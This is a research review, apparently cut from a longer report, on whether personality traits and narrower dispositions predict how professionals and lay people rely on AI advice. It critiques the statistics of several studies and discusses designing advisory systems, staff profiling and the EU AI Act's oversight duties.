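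Extraversion was the weakest predictor of attitudes toward AI. Its correlation with positive attitudes in Japan was highly significant because the sample was large, but it explained less than 1% of the variation, and extraversion had no reliable relationship with negative attitudes. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025), which compared British and Arab participants, also reports that personality mattered less than expected. Conscientiousness was more influential in the Arab sample and openness in the British one.

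*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people believed specific predictions about themselves, which is closer to stated trust. The 238 participants answered questions about their star sign and personality and played an investment game. They then read three forecasts of how they would invest in future, supposedly based on AI, astrology and a personality test. The researchers had written the forecasts in advance, and all three made essentially the same prediction. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each one seemed.

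Participants who were more conscientious believed the predictions less. According to the paper, this was true for all three sources, which would suggest a general caution about predictions rather than a particular distrust of AI.

But the analysis could not have shown whether the effect of conscientiousness differed between the sources. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), the thesis version of the study, gives the full statistical model, which includes interactions between the source and characteristics such as paranormal beliefs and attitudes to AI, but not between the source and any Big Five trait. The model therefore estimates one effect of conscientiousness for all three sources. The effect could be the same for each, or strong for astrology and weak for AI. The study also did not test whether participants acted on the predictions.

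### Software developers and current AI tools

Most of these experiments used invented or simple systems. In *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed research on personality and language models and then surveyed professional software developers who use such models.

The review covers 12 studies, none of them about developers. Nearly all the studies that measured the Big Five linked at least one trait to people's opinions or use of AI, but the traits differed between studies. Two studies found that more extraverted people considered AI tools easier to use, while another found that they considered them less useful. More neurotic people mostly had less favourable opinions of AI and used it less, although one study found that they had fewer concerns. In another study, the Big Five's effects largely disappeared once the researchers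 accounted for other differences between participants.

Almost every study found at least one significant association, which is not surprising. If the tests are independent, a study of five traits and one outcome has a 23% chance of at least one significant result by luck alone, and a study with four outcomes has a 64% chance. Wittig and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may favour significant findings, and they treat the review as evidence that associations exist, but not of how strong they are.

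Most outcomes in the review are opinions of a tool, such as its perceived usefulness, or how often people use it. Frequent use doesn't necessarily mean reliance, since someone can use a chatbot every day and check everything it produces. The outcome closest to reliance was whether people intended to follow a language model's advice. In that study, more agreeable people were more likely to say they would, but neither extraversion nor neuroticism was related to this intention.

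Wittig and colleagues surveyed 29 developers at three companies in early 2025, and 11 of them answered again a year later. The developers mainly used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They completed a 30-statement personality questionnaire and reported their expectations of the tools and their experiences at work and in private projects.

More extraverted developers reported better experiences in private projects. For each extra point of extraversion, developers rated their experience 0.34 points better on a five-point scale in the first survey (p = 0.04) and 0.46 points better in the second (p = 0.01). This is the most consistent result, but the second survey does not independently confirm the first because it included some of the same people.

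More agreeable developers reported more negative experiences at work in the first survey but more positive ones in the second. The first result disappeared when the researchers looked only at the 11 developers who answered both surveys. Neuroticism was not reliably related to anything.

The survey is too small to support firm conclusions. In the first round, the researchers estimated 25 relationships between traits and opinions. Two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In the second round, they estimated six numbers in each analysis from only 11 people, so a model could easily appear to fit very well. Wittig and colleagues describe the work as exploratory.

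The survey also measured how developers felt about AI tools, not whether they accepted wrong code. An extraverted developer who enjoys using Copilot could be better or worse than her colleagues at catching its mistakes.

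## Propensity to trust technology and other narrower dispositions

The Big Five traits describe how people behave in most areas of life, so any influence they have on responses to AI advice is probably indirect. Researchers have therefore also studied narrower dispositions, most of which concern technology. These dispositions are still lasting, unlike trust in a particular system, which can fall after a bad recommendation.

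Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured four of them in dermatologists.

| Disposition | Meaning | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust technology | A general tendency to trust automated systems, before experience with a particular one | "Technology is reliable" |
| Affinity for technology | Enjoyment of exploring technical systems | "I like to occupy myself in greater detail with technical systems" |
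| Control beliefs | Belief in one's own ability to master technology | "Even if I encounter resistance, I continue to work on technical problems" |
| Need for cognition | Enjoyment of effortful thinking | "I would prefer complex to simple problems" |

Narrow dispositions such as the propensity to trust technology should predict reliance on AI better than extraversion does. But a question about trusting technology can be so similar to a question about trusting the AI system that a correlation between the answers explains very little.

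### Dermatologists and skin images

The study took place online between June and September 2023. Its 223 participants, most of them recruited through a German professional association, had 15 years' experience on average. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers simulated the AI and told participants that it was right 80% of the time; it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

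An answer counted as right if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion, or 40 or below for a benign one. Anything in between counted as wrong.

| First judgement | AI advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 | 543 |
| All cases | | 5,352 | 3,476 | 1,876 |

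The dermatologists mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Relative AI reliance was 10.04% (139 of 1,384 cases), and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569).

Participants were right in 63.9% of cases alone and 64.9% with the AI. This gain is statistically reliable but small, at about 0.22 standard deviations. (That figure comes from the reported t value, because the paper's abstract appears to give a different statistic as the effect size by mistake.) They would have been right in 79% of cases if they had always followed the AI.

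Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could distinguish right advice from wrong to some extent, because they moved slightly further towards right advice. But they moved only about a tenth of the way towards either kind, and the two reliance scores suggest the opposite, adding up to 0.96, just below the 1 that random switching would give. The dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice, but corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice.

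The scoring may explain part of this. A doctor who moves from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion is counted as abandoning a right answer, but one who moves from 35 to 55 gets no credit for moving towards the truth. The five images with wrong advice were also harder. The dermatologists' first answers were right in 51% of those cases, compared with 67% of the others, so they may have been less sure of their right answers there. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether they could recognise the AI's errors.

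### What predicted the dermatologists' reliance

Dermatologists with a greater propensity to trust technology reported more trust in this AI system, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Each extra point of propensity on a five-point scale had an estimated effect of 0.024 on the weight of advice through stated trust (95% interval 0.008 to 0.042).

Through the same route, an extra point of propensity to trust raised relative AI reliance by 2.5 percentage points and lowered relative self-reliance by 3.0. Doctors who were more inclined to trust therefore accepted more of the AI's corrections and, by about the same amount, more of its errors. These results don't support Lee and See's suggestion that people with a high propensity to trust are better at judging when automation is trustworthy.

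The link between trust and reliance is weaker than the paper suggests. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. According to Küper and colleagues, it also explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but their own test statistic (F = 13.9, with 222 degrees of freedom) implies much less:

Share of variation explained = 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) = 5.9%

The square root of 0.059 is 0.24, so the researchers seem to have reported the correlation as the share of variation. Their 21% figure for relative self-reliance has the same problem and should be about 4%.

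The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The dermatologists rated their trust after the task, and someone who had just followed the AI several times might rate it as trustworthy for that reason. The researchers had planned a single model that included all the dispositions, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed each disposition separately.

The other three dispositions predicted neither trust nor reliance. The table shows the change for each extra point on the questionnaire.

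| Disposition | Change in stated trust | Change in weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity for technology | 0.055 (p = 0.40) | −0.013 (p = 0.37) |
| Control beliefs | 0.045 (p = 0.59) | −0.026 (p = 0.20) |
| Need for cognition | −0.062 (p = 0.50) | 0.010 (p = 0.60) |

More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less. Each extra year of experience lowered the weight of advice by 0.001 through trust, or about 0.02 over twenty years, and experience had a further effect that did not run through trust. Years of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, so greater skill does not appear to justify their caution. The AI also helped dermatologists with more than five years' experience about as much as it helped the others (gains of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, respectively).

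Age is another possible explanation, since experienced doctors are usually older. Among the French recruiters, trust in the algorithm was 0.016 points lower for each additional year of age, but it was not reliably related to recruiting experience.

Dermatologists who were more confident in their first answers followed the AI less and were also more accurate. However, some correlation between confidence and accuracy was inevitable, because the study treated slider positions near either end as confident and counted every position near the middle as wrong.

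### Lay people classifying art

In an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer (*Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*), 250 people from the general public sorted works of art into periods with advice from an AI. Propensity to trust, affinity for technology and control beliefs all predicted trust, which affected reliance. Of these, only propensity to trust mattered among the dermatologists.

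The lay participants also trusted the AI more, accepted more of its corrections and gave up more of their own correct answers. Küper and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a subject fall back on their general feelings about technology, while doctors judge the advice by what they know about skin.

This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in task and apparent stakes as well as in expertise. The dermatologist study, with 223 people, had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.19 or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of affinity or control beliefs. Propensity to trust is the only disposition that predicted trust in both experiments.

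### Recruiters who may have answered the same question twice

Propensity to trust automated systems was also by far the strongest predictor of the French recruiters' trust in the algorithm's advice. Each point on the 7-point propensity scale was associated with 0.756 points more trust on a 9-point scale (standard error 0.060), holding the recruiters' other characteristics constant. The full regression explained about 42% of the variation in trust, but judging by the published figures, it would have explained only about 8% without propensity.

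However, the recruiters may largely have answered the same question twice. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux measured propensity to trust with nine statements about algorithmic decision support systems, including that they "are reliable" and "are deceptive", adapted from a scale for measuring trust in automated systems. They then compared the answers with how trustworthy the recruiters considered the recommendation from HR Predict, which is one such system. Most of the recruiters had never used one, so HR Predict may have been the only example they had in mind. The dermatologists' questionnaire overlapped less with their trust ratings because it asked about technology in general.

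The recruiters rated their trust in the recommendation after the task, but the paper does not report whether they completed the propensity scale before or after seeing the advice. If they completed it afterwards, their answers may partly reflect their opinion of HR Predict instead of a disposition they already had. Even if they completed it first, some may have matched their later trust ratings to their earlier answers to be consistent.

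Only recruiters who received the algorithm's advice answered these questions. The others were not asked how reliable they considered recruitment experts in general, and their answers might have predicted trust in the human expert just as well. The result therefore can't show that trust in algorithms depends more on disposition than trust in experts does.

Propensity strongly predicted stated trust (coefficient 0.756), but this is better read as a sign that recruiters' opinions were consistent than as an explanation of why they trusted the algorithm. The result would be more informative if propensity also predicted their choices, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux left it out of their analysis of who followed the algorithm's wrong advice. Stated trust was not reliably related to those choices.

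### Attachment anxiety and the source of advice

Neither the dermatologist study nor the art study included a human advisor. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) compared AI and human advisors and examined attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection in close relationships.

In the first experiment, 196 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice from a human or an AI, and estimated again. People with more attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, but not on the human's. Attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness, was not associated with a preference for either source.

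In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 248 people to groups and tried to induce a different attachment style in each group before the same task. They report the same pattern, which makes it less likely that some other difference between anxious and secure people explains the result.

Most personality studies of AI advice don't compare sources this way, but the samples here were small for such a comparison. With about 98 people per source, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two correlations only if the difference was at least about 0.39, which would be unusually large for a personality trait. Small studies that find significant effects also tend to overestimate them. Shu and colleagues suggest that anxious people find AI advice attractive because it carries no threat of rejection, but this explanation would need a separate test. The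 participants were also not professionals.

### Observing reliance instead of asking about personality

Küper and colleagues raise the possibility that need for cognition may have failed to predict the dermatologists' reliance because the AI gave them only a number, with no reasons to think about. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used a task that required more thought. American adults recruited online played doctors who applied a list of rules to sick aliens' symptoms to decide which medicine to prescribe. The AI explained its recommendations, of which 60% were the best choice, 20% were second-best and 20% were wrong.

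The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant repeated, then split participants at the median. In both experiments, with 159 and 316 participants, people who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too.

The published statistics imply that about 70% of participants stayed in the same group, compared with 50% by chance. A person's true tendency may be more stable than that, because the scores were imprecise. In the second experiment, participants without a timer took about 76 seconds per puzzle, so they saw only about three flawed recommendations in each half.

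Questionnaires were much worse at predicting who over-relied. Neither need for cognition nor any of the Big Five traits was a significant predictor. The questionnaires were short (four questions for need for cognition and two for most of the Big Five traits), so they could have missed weak relationships.

Stable behaviour can have causes other than a stable attitude to AI. Someone who finds the puzzles hard, or doesn't want to work on them, will accept flawed advice throughout the session. People who over-relied also answered faster, which suggests that they did so partly because they put in less effort.

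The tendency also depended on working conditions. In the first experiment, over-reliance in the first five minutes predicted later behaviour only among participants who had started under time pressure, although the analysis of those who had started without a timer included only 41 people.

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested how quickly they could identify people who over-rely on AI. They gave 147 new participants occasional "probe questions", puzzles on which the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. They correctly classified 92% of participants from responses to two of these questions. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI, need for cognition and openness did not improve accuracy.

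The 92% probably overstates how well two probes predict future behaviour, because the researchers classified participants by their over-reliance on all the puzzles in the first half of the session, including the probes.

Participants who over-relied had lower need for cognition (p = 0.04) and lower openness (p = 0.02), but neither result would remain significant after correcting for testing six traits. Neuroticism, the Big Five trait closest to significance in the earlier study, showed no relationship this time.

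Some researchers still find need for cognition useful. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as one factor in deciding what kind of help an AI system should give. Harvard's engineering school describes two later experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, in which a system adjusted its help to each person's need for cognition and skill and to the AI's confidence. When the researchers optimised the system for accuracy, participants made better decisions than with a fixed form of help. The system used all three kinds of information together, so the experiments don't show how much measuring need for cognition contributed.

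An employer who wants to know which staff accept wrong recommendations would therefore probably learn more from a few test cases with known answers than from a personality questionnaire. How people handle such cases already reflects their skill, effort, workload and the particular AI system. Because these can change, the results may not last. Swaroop and colleagues think that over-reliance may vary with the task and even with how someone feels that day, and neither of their studies retested people on a second task or a second day.

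Test cases with wrong advice also detect only one kind of mistake, which is accepting bad advice. The dermatologists would have done well on them, because they kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Their more common mistake was to reject good advice. They gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice but kept 1,245 wrong answers after correct advice.

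## What follows for the design of advisory systems

The dermatologists kept 1,245 wrong answers after correct AI advice, which seems to support the common inference that professionals distrust AI advice and that designers should raise their trust in it. Suppose a campaign had persuaded them to switch to the AI's answer in another 10% of the cases where either they or the AI, but not both, had the right answer. Because the AI was right in 71% of those cases, they would have corrected about 138 more wrong answers and given up about 57 more right ones, a net gain of about 81 right answers, or 1.5 percentage points.

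The same campaign would do harm where people already follow wrong advice. In the first French experiment, the algorithm's wrong recommendation changed the outcome for a net 29 of the 148 recruiters who received it, and more trust could only have increased that number. Whether more reliance helps depends on who is right more often when the professional and the system disagree, which a trust rating does not measure.

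A designer could also raise trust ratings considerably without changing many decisions, because stated trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how much the dermatologists relied on the AI.

It is better to help people tell right advice from wrong. If the dermatologists had corrected those 138 answers without giving up any more right ones, they would have gained 138 instead of 81. This kind of improvement is worth having whether the system is right 60% or 95% of the time.

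Appropriate reliance is also harder to achieve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, it rose from 61.8% with the plainest of four versions of an AI system to 66.9% with the richest, but only because participants followed the AI more often. Across all versions, they overrode about 28% of its right recommendations and 39% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

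The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, more than any of the four groups. Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance, not appropriate reliance. A designer who aims only for a high overall score will therefore tend to build a system that people follow uncritically.

### Do interventions against algorithm aversion improve reliance?

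Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions reduced aversion by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who received an intervention would show less aversion than a randomly chosen person who did not about 56% of the time. Interventions that changed the context of the interaction, rather than the person or the algorithm, had the largest average effect (0.55 standard deviations, or about 65% by the same comparison).

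These figures measure increases in reliance, or in willingness to rely, but not whether people rely on the right recommendations. By this measure, an intervention that made people accept every recommendation would look very successful. The two interventions that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither helps a recruiter tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong. They could still be useful where someone has first checked that the system is very accurate and that professionals ignore it.

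Feedback is a more promising way to teach people when to rely on a system, because a recruiter who never learns how her choices turned out has little chance of discovering which recommendations were bad. However, there is little direct evidence that it works. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 included conditions with feedback on outcomes. Three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, and none randomly varied whether people received feedback.

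### Should systems adapt to personality?

Another common inference is that a system should adapt to each user's personality, because personality predicts who accepts AI advice. For example, an extraverted recruiter might get more warnings, and a neurotic recruiter might get more reassurance.

The strongest correlations between a Big Five trait and recruiters' trust in the algorithm were about 0.2. If both the trait and trust follow a bell curve, a correlation of r gives this chance that someone above the median on the trait is also above the median in trust:

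Chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.201 / 3.142 = 0.564. If a recruiter is more extraverted than most of her colleagues, the chance that she is also more trusting than most of them is therefore about 56%, rather than 50%. In a department of 100 recruiters, a system that treated the 50 more extraverted ones as the trusting half would misclassify about 44 people, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. The correlation would have to be about 0.7 for the system to classify three-quarters of them correctly.

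That calculation is about stated trust. Extraversion and neuroticism were not detectably related to whether recruiters followed the algorithm's wrong advice, so the best guess for reliance stays close to 50%.

Even a strong correlation between a personality trait and trust would not be enough to justify adapting the system to that trait. Suppose extraverted recruiters follow far more wrong advice than the rest, but everyone makes fewer mistakes when they have to read the CVs before seeing the recommendation. The employer should then give everyone that version. Adapting the system helps only if people who differ on the trait do better with different versions, and the correlation can't show that.

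### The experiment that paired personalities

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested whether different people do better with different AI systems. In October 2024, 1,258 Americans recruited online each spent up to 40 minutes making display advertisements for a think tank's report with an AI agent. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images. The researchers measured participants' Big Five traits with a 10-statement questionnaire and instructed each agent to behave as if it were high or low on each trait, with the level chosen at random. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

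Ju and Aral report that some pairings of people and AI agents lowered the quality of the advertisements. The largest drop was 0.39 standard deviations, for extraverted people working with a conscientious agent. Quality fell by 0.29 standard deviations for conscientious people with an agreeable agent and by 0.26 for neurotic people with a conscientious one.

The figures make the effects look larger than they would be for most people, because the statistical model compares participants at opposite ends of each trait's scale. If two people a quarter of the scale apart in extraversion were both given a conscientious agent, the effect on them would differ by only about 0.10 standard deviations. The instructions also changed the agents' behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on the researchers' measures.

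The researchers then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements with text rated one standard deviation better got 7.0% more clicks per view. Multiplying 7.0% by 0.39, Ju and Aral estimate that a good pairing could raise clicks per view by about 2.7%. This assumes that a better overall rating caused by pairing has the same effect as a better rating of the text.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent's style can suit some people better than others in joint creative work. The agents' traits were assigned at random, and the three effects survived a correction for testing many combinations. However, none of the pairings reliably changed how participants rated the teamwork. A simple rule such as "similar personalities work well together" would not have predicted the pattern, so an employer would have to test the combinations for each task, and probably again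 for each new model.

Ju and Aral's study provides much less evidence about advice to professionals. Participants worked with the agent to make something, and the agent gave no recommendations that could be right or wrong, so the study did not measure whether anyone relied on the AI appropriately. Ju and Aral also found signs that the agents in the three worst pairings pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more. A recruiter might find such an agent pleasant to work with, but if it rarely contradicts her, it will not catch her mistakes.

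A company may also get part of the benefit without measuring anyone's personality. Across all participants, the text was better when the agent acted extraverted and worse when it acted conscientious, so the company could change the agent's style for everyone.

Adapting to a user's background has not worked better. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people read experts' recommendation for a fictional city's flood-protection budget and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, and decided again. Some assistants explained their arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and some were warm in tone. Neither feature detectably changed how many people reversed their decisions. The plain, neutral assistant lowered participants' confidence in the experts the most.

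### The problem of profiling staff

To adapt a system to personality, an employer has to collect personality scores from people who can't easily refuse. A neuroticism score is close to mental health information, and staff may worry that it will be used in promotion decisions. They can also game the questionnaire, since a recruiter who learns that "relaxed" people get fewer compulsory checks has a good reason to describe herself as relaxed.

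EU law may also apply. According to a June 2026 note by the law firm Faegre Drinker on the European Commission's draft guidelines, the EU's AI Act treats several workplace uses of AI as high-risk, which brings extra legal duties. These uses include allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. A system that sent difficult applications to the more conscientious recruiters would probably count as high-risk. One that only changed the layout of each recruiter's screen might not, unless the employer also used the data to assess the recruiter. The European Commission warns in *Employment* that monitoring workers' performance and behaviour may undermine their rights to data protection and privacy.

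These are large costs for a prediction that is right 56% of the time.

### Asking for a first judgement and explaining the advice

A system can withhold its recommendation until the professional has entered her own judgement. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", the use of features that make users think before they accept an answer. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), earlier research found that such features reduced over-reliance. Recording her first judgement also makes it possible to check whether the advice changed it, and the first French experiment had no such record.

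Requiring professionals to make a first judgement before they see the system's advice takes time. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each of 300 applications before seeing the ranking needs ten hours, and the company may have bought the system to save those hours. She may also become attached to her first answer and reject good advice. The dermatologists barely changed their first answers, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether giving those answers was the reason. It may make sense to require a first judgement only where a mistake would be serious and the system is often wrong.

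Advisory systems can also explain their recommendations, but longer explanations are not always better. In the experiment by Commerford and Holman, the audit managers who read a detailed memo no longer gave the AI less weight than the human specialist, but about half of this change came from relying less on the human. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports from earlier work that explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions. Cited sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. However, the physicians who used a language model usually gave up their own right answer when they thought a cited source supported a wrong one.

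How easily people can check the advice could explain both results. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to digest. A recruiter cannot check an explanation like "Strong leadership profile", but she can find a mistake in seconds in one like "The job requires five years of payroll management; the CV lists two, from 2021 to 2023". Quoting the CV helps only if she reads the quotation and it includes any evidence against the recommendation as well as the evidence for it.

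### Stating how accurate the system is

In *A meta‑analysis of the weight of advice in decision‑making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that information about an advisor's quality was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave to advice. Stating a system's accuracy is therefore an easy way to correct mistaken beliefs about it, such as those of a doctor who hasn't looked into diagnostic AI since 2022.

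A single accuracy figure can help a recruiter decide how much to rely on a system overall, but not when to rely on it more or less. Suppose a screening system is right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for accountants and 60% for designers. A recruiter who knows only the 80% figure will follow it too little for accountants and too much for designers. Separate figures for each occupation would help her more. So would a confidence score for each recommendation, if recommendations with higher scores are right more often. The figures also need to come from cases like the employer's own and be updated when the system changes.

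Vaguer descriptions can raise reliance without this benefit. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) asked auditors to check a client's patent valuation, which their firm's algorithm contradicted. They told the auditors that the algorithm either learned from new information or was static. When the economic outlook was more uncertain, auditors proposed larger corrections if they thought the algorithm could learn. In a second experiment, participants played accounting managers and gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. The same pattern appeared in the weight of advice, which measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice they receive.

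The auditors' reasoning was sensible, since a formula built for calm conditions may fail in a crisis. But learning systems can also learn the wrong things, and calling a system "learning" doesn't show that it has performed well. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from five studies with 1,167 participants, who were paid according to their results. Participants used algorithms more when they were labelled as learning, and the difference grew once the advice became accurate enough. The label may have made people somewhat more responsive to good advice, as well as more willing to take advice in general.

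### Letting users give input to the AI

Auditors have to defend the figures they accept, so they may be more willing to use an estimate if they helped shape it. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) study how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI, and connect this question to how much control auditors feel they have.

Research outside auditing suggests that the kind of control matters. In *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), online participants were less averse to an algorithm when they could choose how it was trained, but not when they could change its inputs. Letting people adjust the algorithm's results also helped, though the study only partly reproduced earlier findings. Combining control over the process with control over the results worked no better than either alone.

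In hiring, outside checks may matter more than the user's own control. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* reports an experiment in which 181 people judged how well fictional applicants fitted a job. The experiment compared a basic AI system with three versions that added controls, some for the user and some for a third party. Only third-party verification reliably increased the weight participants gave to the advice, by 0.27 (95% interval about 0.07 to 0.47). The other versions with added controls also had higher averages than the basic system, but these differences could be due to chance. The published statistics imply 187 participants, not 181, so the analysis may contain a small error.

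All of these studies again measured how much people used the advice, not whether they used it well. Letting users give input also makes the advice less independent. If a recruiter tells a system to favour candidates from large companies, its recommendations will match hers more often, and she may take this as confirmation of a preference she gave it. An audit firm that lets staff adjust the AI's assumptions should therefore show the original estimate next to the adjusted one.

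### Showing human and AI advice together

Agreement between a human expert and an AI system can be strong evidence that their recommendation is right. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a choice between two applicants, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 68% of cases, and when they do, they will be right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If the expert sees the AI's answer first and always copies it, they will agree every time but be right only 80% of the time. A recruiter who sees two matching recommendations can't tell whether the expert reached theirs independently or copied the AI, so the expert should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

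Disagreement between advisors is a useful warning that a case needs more attention, but users may not give it that attention. The French recruiters chose the better applicant less often when the expert and the algorithm contradicted each other than when they had no advice. When recommendations conflict, a system could hide both and show the points on which they differ, such as whether an applicant's management experience counts. This suggestion is untested, and paying for a second advisor on every application would remove much of the saving from automation.

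The order of the two sources may matter too. In the flood-budget experiment, participants talked to the AI last, and most of those who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it, whichever assistant they had. Every participant talked to an AI, so a person with the same arguments might have persuaded them just as well. The scenario also had no correct answer. But a designer who wants an expert's view to influence decisions should probably not let a fluent chatbot argue against it unopposed.

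### Adapting to observed reliance

A system can observe how people respond to advice instead of asking about their personality. In the experiments with alien patients, over-reliance was fairly stable within a session: about 70% of participants stayed in the same half of the group when ranked by over-reliance. A personality trait would need a correlation of nearly 0.6 with over-reliance to predict it equally well.

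A system could ask for a recruiter's own judgement before showing its recommendation, but only if that recruiter has recently accepted several recommendations known to be wrong. This would spare other recruiters the extra work. A recruiter who rejects every recommendation needs evidence that the system is accurate rather than more obstacles.

This approach has some of the same problems as personality profiling. A log of each recruiter's mistakes is performance data, and if the employer uses the system to monitor or evaluate recruiters, the system falls into the AI Act's high-risk category. A recruiter who accepted two bad recommendations on a busy Friday might be careful again on Monday. The system would be fairer if it adjusted itself, let the classification expire after a few weeks and kept individual results away from managers.

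### Testing a design before deployment

Because a design can raise reliance without improving it, an employer should test how well its own staff separate right advice from wrong. The test has to include both right and wrong advice, in line with the account of appropriate reliance in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). It could work as follows:

1. Collect old or invented cases for which specialists have agreed on the right answer, so that no real applicant is affected.
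2. Attach a recommendation to each case, and make some of them wrong in ways that the real system is known to be wrong.
3. Tell staff that the test includes errors, but not where they are.
4. Randomly assign staff to one of the designs.
5. Record each person's first decision, show the advice and record the final decision.
6. Calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for each design.

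Suppose an employer compares two designs, each with a separate group of 50 recruiters who judge 20 cases apiece. Design A shows a recommendation with a confident summary. Design B shows the same recommendation with the relevant lines of the CV, including those that count against the recommendation. The advice is wrong in a quarter of the cases, and for simplicity the first judgements are equally good in both groups.

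| First judgement | Advice | Cases per design | Final answer right, design A | Final answer right, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong | Right | 250 | 175 | 150 |
| Right | Wrong | 150 | 60 | 105 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 735 | 755 |

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 66% | 49% |
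| Relative AI reliance | 175 / 250 = 0.70 | 150 / 250 = 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 60 / 150 = 0.40 | 105 / 150 = 0.70 |
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Recruiters with design B were better at telling right advice from wrong and made 20 more correct decisions. An employer who measured only acceptance would still choose design A.

That doesn't settle the choice, because the test deliberately contains more errors than the real system would make. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time in practice and the recruiters behave as they did in the test. Out of 1,000 decisions, they would get 834 right with design A and 822 with design B. Recruiters accept good advice more often with design A, which matters more when nearly all of the advice is good. If they behave as they did in the test, the two designs would lead to equally many right decisions when the system is right about 84% of the time.

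The employer also has to decide which mistakes are worse. At 90% accuracy, recruiters would abandon 36 right answers because of wrong advice with design A and 18 with design B. If the employer considers such a mistake twice as bad as an error the recruiter would have made anyway, design B is again slightly better.

Design A's advantage might also be due to chance. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 0.19 to 0.41 for relative self-reliance and about 0.02 to 0.18 for relative AI reliance. The real intervals would be wider because each recruiter made 20 decisions.

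A short test can also overstate how alert people will be later, because people who know that a quarter of the advice may be wrong will be more alert than people who have used a reliable system for six months. The employer should therefore repeat the test later, with a few known errors mixed into training cases. Chatbots need extra care because a recruiter may keep her choice of applicant but copy the chatbot's false reason for it into her report. A record of decisions would not show this.

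### What EU law requires

The AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. According to Faegre Drinker, the Commission's draft guidelines include systems that produce scores, shortlists or rankings in this category, even if a person makes the final decision. HR Predict would therefore probably have counted as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This applies particularly to systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. The Act requires two people to verify a result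 separately only for certain biometric identification systems, not for recruitment.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category, which includes recruitment.

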